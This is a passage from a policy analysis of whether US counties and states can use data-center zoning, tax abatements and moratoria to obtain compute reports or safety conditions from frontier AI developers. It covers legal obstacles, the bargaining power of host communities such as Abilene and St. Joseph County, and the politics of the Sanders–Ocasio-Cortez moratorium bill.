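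The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had not advanced by September. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If passed, either bill could cancel clauses that counties have already negotiated, because the constitutional rule against impairing contracts binds states and not Congress.

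In 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state and local AI laws that would have stopped local governments from restricting data centers, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* (2026). The moratorium never became law. In August 2026 a House Republican introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which would bar federal agencies from overriding local zoning, siting and permitting of data centers on land that the federal government doesn't own. The bill would protect a county's power to refuse a campus, but probably not a contract clause about AI safety.

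### Speech, public money and interstate commerce

The First Amendment also limits a government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most lenient when a government requires plain facts. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. Courts are stricter when a government demands opinions. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Megawatts and chip counts are facts, and a certificate that a company followed its framework is mostly factual. A clause that made the company rate the dangers of its own models would be much easier to challenge in court.

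The closest current case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI sued in federal court to block the law, according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*. The judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he required specific evidence of harm to trade secrets. He also suggested that the law would survive intermediate scrutiny, a test that requires an important public purpose and a reasonable fit between that purpose and the rule. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in July 2026 California asked the court to uphold the decision, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The ruling helps counties, but it is an early decision by one trial judge.

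xAI also failed to get an injunction in Minnesota, against a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The judge did not discuss whether the speech claim was likely to succeed, and denied the request mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). A company that accepted a tax break for two years and then asked a court to suspend its reporting duty would probably face a similar objection.

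Governments have more freedom when they attach conditions to money, but they can't use a benefit to control what the recipient does elsewhere. In Speiser v. Randall (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against California for making veterans sign a loyalty oath to get a property-tax exemption. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), it struck down a rule that made groups fighting HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal funds. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't make the groups profess its view as their own.

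The capacity report easily passes this test because it covers only the subsidized site. The training-run notice must give the size of the whole run, "wherever the rest takes place". A company could argue that the county is using a tax break on one campus to get information about all the company's other campuses. The county could answer that it needs the total to interpret the local share. Limiting the notice to work on the site would be legally safer but would miss runs split between sites.

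The same wording raises a question about interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer limits on state and local laws from that power. The executive order accuses some states of regulating beyond their borders. That argument weakened after National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the pork came from other states. The Court rejected the idea that a law is automatically invalid because it affects conduct elsewhere. A reporting duty that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike should be fairly safe.

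A clause that reserved computing for local customers, as Brazil's tax scheme does for its domestic market, would be much riskier. In Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison (1997), the Court struck down a Maine property-tax exemption that favored charities serving mainly state residents. The Court also refused to treat the exemption as a purchase, which is another reason to doubt that a county acts as a buyer when it grants an abatement.

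The objection a county is most likely to hear is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and careful drafting can do more to answer this objection than any other. In Monsanto, the company had no claim over data that it submitted knowing that the government might disclose it, but it could have a claim over data it submitted when the law promised secrecy. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. These rulings are another reason for the contract to specify which figures will be public before the company hands anything over. The county also shouldn't promise more secrecy than its state's public records law allows.

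### How the clauses compare

A state legislature could remove some of the local obstacles by authorizing counties to require compute reports, making reporting a condition of the state's sales-tax exemption, and repealing the state's own limits on local AI rules. It could not remove the federal obstacles, because the Constitution and acts of Congress bind states as well as counties. A state statute could also attract more federal attention than one county's contract, because the executive order directed agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws.

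The ratings below are judgments because courts have not tested clauses like these. The contract column assumes that state law lets the county add terms to its incentive agreements.

| Clause | Risk as a zoning condition | Risk in an incentive contract under current law | Risk if the FRONTIER Act passes | Main speech or secrecy problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts and chip counts | Low for megawatts, moderate for chips | Low | Low | Company may call chip counts a trade secret |
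| Names of tenants and large customers | High, because zoning governs use and not users | Low to moderate | Low | Customer lists may be trade secrets |
| Notice of large training runs | High, because it has little link to the land | Moderate | High if the purpose is safety | Covers work outside the subsidized site |
| Safety certificate and incident notice | High, and California bars it by statute | Moderate to high | High | Could turn into compelled opinion |
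| Outside inspection | High, because the owner must pay | Low for counting chips, moderate for job records | Low for counting chips, high for job records | Job records may expose a developer's methods |

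## Judging how much bargaining power host communities have

A company can refuse to sign a compute clause even if the clause is lawful. Whether it signs depends on how burdensome the clause is and how much better the site is than its next choice. Reporting megawatts and chip counts is almost no burden. A condition that changed how a company trains its models could be a large burden, and few communities are in a position to ask for such a condition. Andy Masley, a writer on data centers who also worries about risks from advanced AI, estimates that frontier training happens at about a dozen campuses.

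### The hosts of the largest campuses

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers. In late November 2026 the five largest, all in the United States, held 4,419 MW of computing equipment, 28% of the total. The table lists three of these five and Meta's unfinished campus in Louisiana. The planned sizes come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Campus | Host | Known users | Computing equipment |
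|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW now, 1,531 MW planned for 2027 |
| New Carlisle | St. Joseph County, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW now, 1,925 MW planned for 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW now |
| Hyperion | Richland Parish, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW planned for 2028 |

Cedar Rapids, Iowa, may soon host more computing power than any of today's campuses. Epoch AI projects that the QTS site there will have the computing power of 3.5 million H100 chips in November 2027, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. It lists no user for the site. The city's contract, described earlier, contains no terms about computing.

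Abilene began its deal with the developer Lancium in 2021, years before the public knew OpenAI would use the site. The city and Taylor County granted their first tax abatements in over a decade, according to the Texas Economic Development Council (2025). Lancium leased land to Crusoe, which built the data center for Oracle, which serves OpenAI. The abatement forgives 85% of property tax for ten years, and Construction Owners' *Stargate AI data center nears completion in Abilene* puts the project's value at $3.5 billion. By May 2025 the city's development agency valued the eight buildings at $47 billion. If the same percentage applies to all eight buildings, the tax break grew with the project, as it did in Saline Township.

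*Project Radiance* (2025), a leaflet from the Development Corporation of Abilene, forecasts 400 jobs and yearly property tax of $22.6 million for the city and $18 million for the county over 20 years. The city's share equals 32% of its property-tax budget at the time. Misty Mayo, who heads the agency, says in Oracle's *A conversation about growth* (2026) that hotels are full and hotel-tax revenue has risen. But *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports a housing crisis in Abilene and residents who wonder when the benefits will come. Construction workers' need for places to stay probably explains both the full hotels and the housing crisis.

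In Indiana, St. Joseph County approved one of the state's most generous local packages for Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, which will cost more than $11 billion. In *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (Gerber, 2026), Randy Figg, a county councilman who voted for the package in 2024, says economic development officials had indicated that Amazon would walk away without the tax breaks. He now thinks that was unlikely and calls the vote a major regret. The abatements cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026 and will run for more than 30 years. Figg's change of mind suggests that the council never saw evidence of a rival site, though it doesn't prove that Amazon was bluffing.

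Memphis borders Mississippi, which makes refusing a project less effective. In January 2026 xAI announced a $20 billion data center just across the state line. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes siting as a collective action problem, because a project refused by one community moves to another, and calls for federal action.

In Richland Parish, the public's main leverage was over electricity. Meta's campus needs at least three new fossil-fuel power plants, according to Tech Policy Press' *The real race for an AI moratorium*. Louisiana's elected utility commissioners must approve an agreement to supply that power, so they had more control over the project than the parish did.

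### What an earlier start is worth

A host can ask for at most the difference between what its site is worth to the company and what the company's next best site is worth. Much of that difference comes from how soon each site can open. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, so a company that opens a year late competes against much larger sites.

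Suppose the example campus earns a yearly profit equal to some share of its $20 billion cost, after paying for power, equipment and financing. Opening a month earlier then brings in another month's profit. The table compares that extra profit with the $900 million sales-tax saving on the first servers and with the whole twenty-year exemption, worth about $2.6 billion after discounting.

| Yearly profit as a share of cost | Value of opening a month earlier | Months worth $900 million | Months worth $2.6 billion |
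|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, as in Walczak's model | $55 million | 16 | 47 |
| 10% | $167 million | 5.4 | 16 |
| 20% | $333 million | 2.7 | 8 |
| 10%, with idle servers already on site | $417 million | 2.2 | 6 |

The last row adds the $250 million of value that idle servers lose each month. At a 10% profit, a site that opens a year before its rival is worth $2 billion more to the company. That is more than twice the first sales-tax saving but less than the value of the twenty-year exemption, so a state that refused the exemption could still lose the campus to a slower site in a state that granted it. A county has an easier choice because its 75% abatement is worth $375 million, less than a fifth of the value of opening a year earlier.

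A site's head start usually comes from the utility's spare power, not from anything the county did. But the county can hold up a campus by refusing to rezone the land, and a company with a firm grid connection has a lot to lose from the delay. In Texas, companies have asked the main grid operator to connect 438,595 MW of large new loads, about 90% of them data centers, according to Public Citizen. That is 4.8 times the grid's record demand. Many of these proposals are speculative, but a developer with a firm connection still can't easily replace it.

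Governor Abbott's August demand for information shows how much leverage comes from controlling the grid. Most Texas data centers had not answered the state's water survey, but within about two weeks of calling for a halt to new grid connections, Abbott announced that Vantage and two other companies would comply with his standards. Public Citizen objects that Vantage's promise came too late for part of its project, because the company had already obtained some of its air permits without public notice.

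Communities that remain open to data centers also gain bargaining power when others refuse to host them. In Indiana, 36 of the 92 counties now have moratoria or bans. Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, told Gerber that many local officials did not understand their bargaining power when data centers first came to the state.

Leaving is expensive for a company once it has bought land and started building, but by then the county has usually given up its bargaining power. It regains some when the company wants to expand. The New Carlisle data center is due to grow by 888 MW by 2028, and whether the county gets another vote depends on what its first approval covered. A council can keep more bargaining power by approving one phase at a time. El Paso instead settled the tax terms for all five phases of Meta's campus at the start.

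### What the company can do instead

A company that dislikes a condition in an abatement can give up the abatement and pay the tax. For the example campus that would cost $375 million, so the company would reject any condition that costs it more than that, however badly it wants the site. A zoning refusal is harder to avoid by paying, but zoning is the weakest legal basis for a compute clause (see the previous section).

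Neighboring governments also make different decisions about data centers. *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (The Real Deal, 2026) reports that county commissioners near San Marcos, Texas, rejected a tax-break package for the developer CloudBurst in February 2026 and approved a later version. Also in February, the city of San Marcos turned down a $1.5 billion data center over water supply. Commissioners in Brazoria County refused another developer a tax abatement. A developer with several candidate sites can expect at least one local government to agree to its proposal.

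Even a signed condition might not affect training, because the company can move the work. Anthropic uses chips at both New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, Indiana, and Colossus 2, in Memphis. If St. Joseph County limited training runs, Anthropic could train in Memphis and use the Indiana chips to answer customers' questions. The county would keep its campus and tax revenue but have no influence over the model. A limit would constrain the developer only if every large site it could use had the same one.

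Counties also know little about AI. Local officials who had worked on data centers for years told the Federation of American Scientists that they had learned about community benefits agreements only in the past six months. Most relied on informal calls to colleagues elsewhere because they had no organized way to share experience. Officials who are still learning to write a water clause are unlikely to negotiate well over training runs with a company that employs leading experts in AI.

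A county can probably use a subsidy deal to get information about frontier training, but not control over it. Information is cheap to provide, so companies have little reason to lose a good site by refusing. If reporting cost $1 million a year, twenty years of it would cost the owner $20 million, less than it would lose from four days of delay, assuming a 10% profit.

### How opponents have used their power

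Opposition has grown quickly. The Federation counted two local measures in 2024, six in 2025 and 33 in 2026. Officials it interviewed said complaints used to be about particular problems such as noise but have recently turned into general opposition. Seven in ten Americans would oppose a data center in their area, and 53% would oppose a nuclear plant, according to a Gallup poll cited in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*.

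The table shows what some of the main groups and officials have asked for.

| Who | Action | Stated aims | Is AI safety among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban | Air quality, drinking water, public health | No |
| Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin | Public vote before any tax incentive | Control over tax incentives | No |
| Governor Hochul, New York | Pause of up to a year on state permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Study of energy demand, water and utility costs | No |
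| Indiana officials | Refusal of local abatements | Making rich companies pay their share | No |
| Senator Raphael Warnock, Georgia | Call for a statewide moratorium | No higher bills, pollution, secrecy or "sweetheart deals" | No |
| Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez | National moratorium bill | Federal review of AI, plus jobs, bills, environment and local consent | Yes |

Spotlight PA (2026) quotes Monterey Park's aims, Forkast describes New York's order, and Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) gives Warnock's conditions. A campus could meet all of Warnock's conditions and still be used to train a dangerous model without any safety testing.

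Masley reaches a similar conclusion from a Heatmap poll that asked opponents of data centers to explain their reasons in their own words. Very few gave a reason related to the risks of advanced AI. They might not object to safety rules, but if a company solved their complaints about bills and water, many of them would have no reason to keep opposing it.

Opposition has had political effects. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member who had approved a $6 billion data center, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S.* Port Washington's referendum passed with 66% of the vote, but business groups have challenged it in court. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, supports data centers but said in November that they should not get local abatements.

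The opposition's effect on construction is harder to measure. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* cites a count by the investment firm Bernstein of 38 gigawatts of stalled plans. Totals like these include projects that might never have gone ahead anyway. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) argues that campaigns mostly defeat speculative, early-stage proposals, while well-funded projects overcome opposition, as Oracle's did in Saline Township. Masley knows of no frontier training campus that has been blocked.

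A city that stops offering tax breaks saves money, but it may also give up a useful bargaining tool, because it loses the contract in which it could most safely have required a compute report. To get the report, it would need something else to trade, such as land, water capacity or permission to expand.

### Whether siting is a lever for AI safety

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have made the most direct attempt to connect construction with AI safety. They announced their moratorium in March 2026 as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", in the words of Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, companies could not build or upgrade AI data centers until Congress passed laws on three subjects:

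- The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent job losses.
- New data centers would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills, harming the environment or taking any subsidy, and affected communities could reject them.

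The moratorium would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with powerful racks or liquid cooling. The example campus is 25 times that power threshold. The government would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The bill has gaps as a safety measure. Federal review would be required only before a product's release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, noise, wages and subsidies, but the reports wouldn't have to cover chips, tenants or training runs. The ban on subsidies would also end the deals this bargaining depends on, but communities would gain the power to refuse a campus outright, which is worth much more to them.

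In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, argues that the bill tries to solve too many unrelated problems, which makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She also warns that construction would move abroad. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Middle Eastern data center capacity should grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. Groups that favor lighter regulation, such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute (in *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*), add that the United States would lose ground in global competition. R Street specifically mentions China.

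The objection that developers would build elsewhere is strong against a ban in one state but weaker against a national ban. The two largest planned US campuses, Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Amazon's in New Carlisle, will hold about 4.2 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than the capacity Purser expects in the Middle East. Other countries couldn't quickly make room for all the data centers planned in the US, and the bill's export ban would make it harder.

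The delay each kind of ban would cause is uncertain. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a year-long ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if the blocked data centers didn't move elsewhere. That estimate can't apply to every state, since Texas has 15 of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks and most states have few or none. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* estimates that a year-long national freeze would delay progress by only a few months, because companies would get more out of the chips they have. If compute at the largest site would otherwise keep doubling every seven months, a year's freeze would leave that site with about 30% of the compute it would have had. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference.

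Masley also argues that restrictions make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while leaving training mostly unaffected, which is plausible because a company short of chips can give training priority. He worries too that voters will treat a moratorium as proof that a politician is tough on AI and lose interest in rules for the models themselves. *Sanders's data center moratorium* predicts a backlash in which opponents dismiss later safety laws as left-wing environmentalism.

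Other people concerned about AI risk would accept an alliance with data center opponents anyway. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that a moratorium isn't good policy but supports tolerating parts of one to build a larger bloc against AI companies. A comment on Purser's article compares such an alliance to the housing movement, in which developers, young renters and socialists cooperate despite disliking one another. The prediction that safety would become a left-wing cause has looked less certain since November, when the Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium.

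Supporters of the Sanders bill gained influence in the midterms. Democrats won both chambers, and senior House members, including Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine, have since demanded that Congress pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But Pingree cited energy costs, pollution and health as her reasons, and the bill would need the signature of a president whose administration has promoted data centers.

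The third camp would regulate AI directly. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking construction a tempting shortcut. Purser wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and fund an AI safety institute that could require evaluations of frontier models. *Sanders's data center moratorium* favors a treaty against superintelligence, verified by international monitoring of data centers' compute. These proposals would apply to a developer wherever it trained its models, which no county can do. They also depend on knowing where the compute is, so a local capacity report would help them but could not replace them.

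### If states acted together

Relocation would be less of a problem if many states adopted the same condition. Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa have the most sites, with 37 of the 99 tracked. The five largest campuses are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia, so an agreement covering them would need at least those states, whose politics and utility rules differ widely.

Suppose the best site outside a group of states with shared conditions would open six months later than the best site inside it. At a 10% profit, the delay would cost the owner of the example campus $1 billion, so the group could impose conditions costing up to that much. But a member that dropped the conditions would win the campus. Conditions costing $500 million would give every member a reason to leave, and companies would encourage them to, while a state would gain almost nothing by leaving over conditions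 that cost $20 million. Coordination would therefore work best for reporting, where a single state could already succeed, and could easily break down over limits on training, which need it most.

Federal law would remove developers' incentive to go elsewhere, though it could also block stricter local rules. AI Now wants any federal moratorium to state that it doesn't override them.

States could also coordinate on what they offer. Governor Shapiro's standards in Pennsylvania promise developers faster permits, coordinated state support and tax incentives if they meet his terms, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). The state House voted 134–68 in June to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act. Faster permits cost the public far less than a tax exemption. At a 10% profit, saving two months would be worth $333 million to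 the owner of the example campus, far more than the owner would spend on reporting its chips and tenants. The state would have to save that time by hiring more reviewers, not by cutting the public hearings where residents can object.
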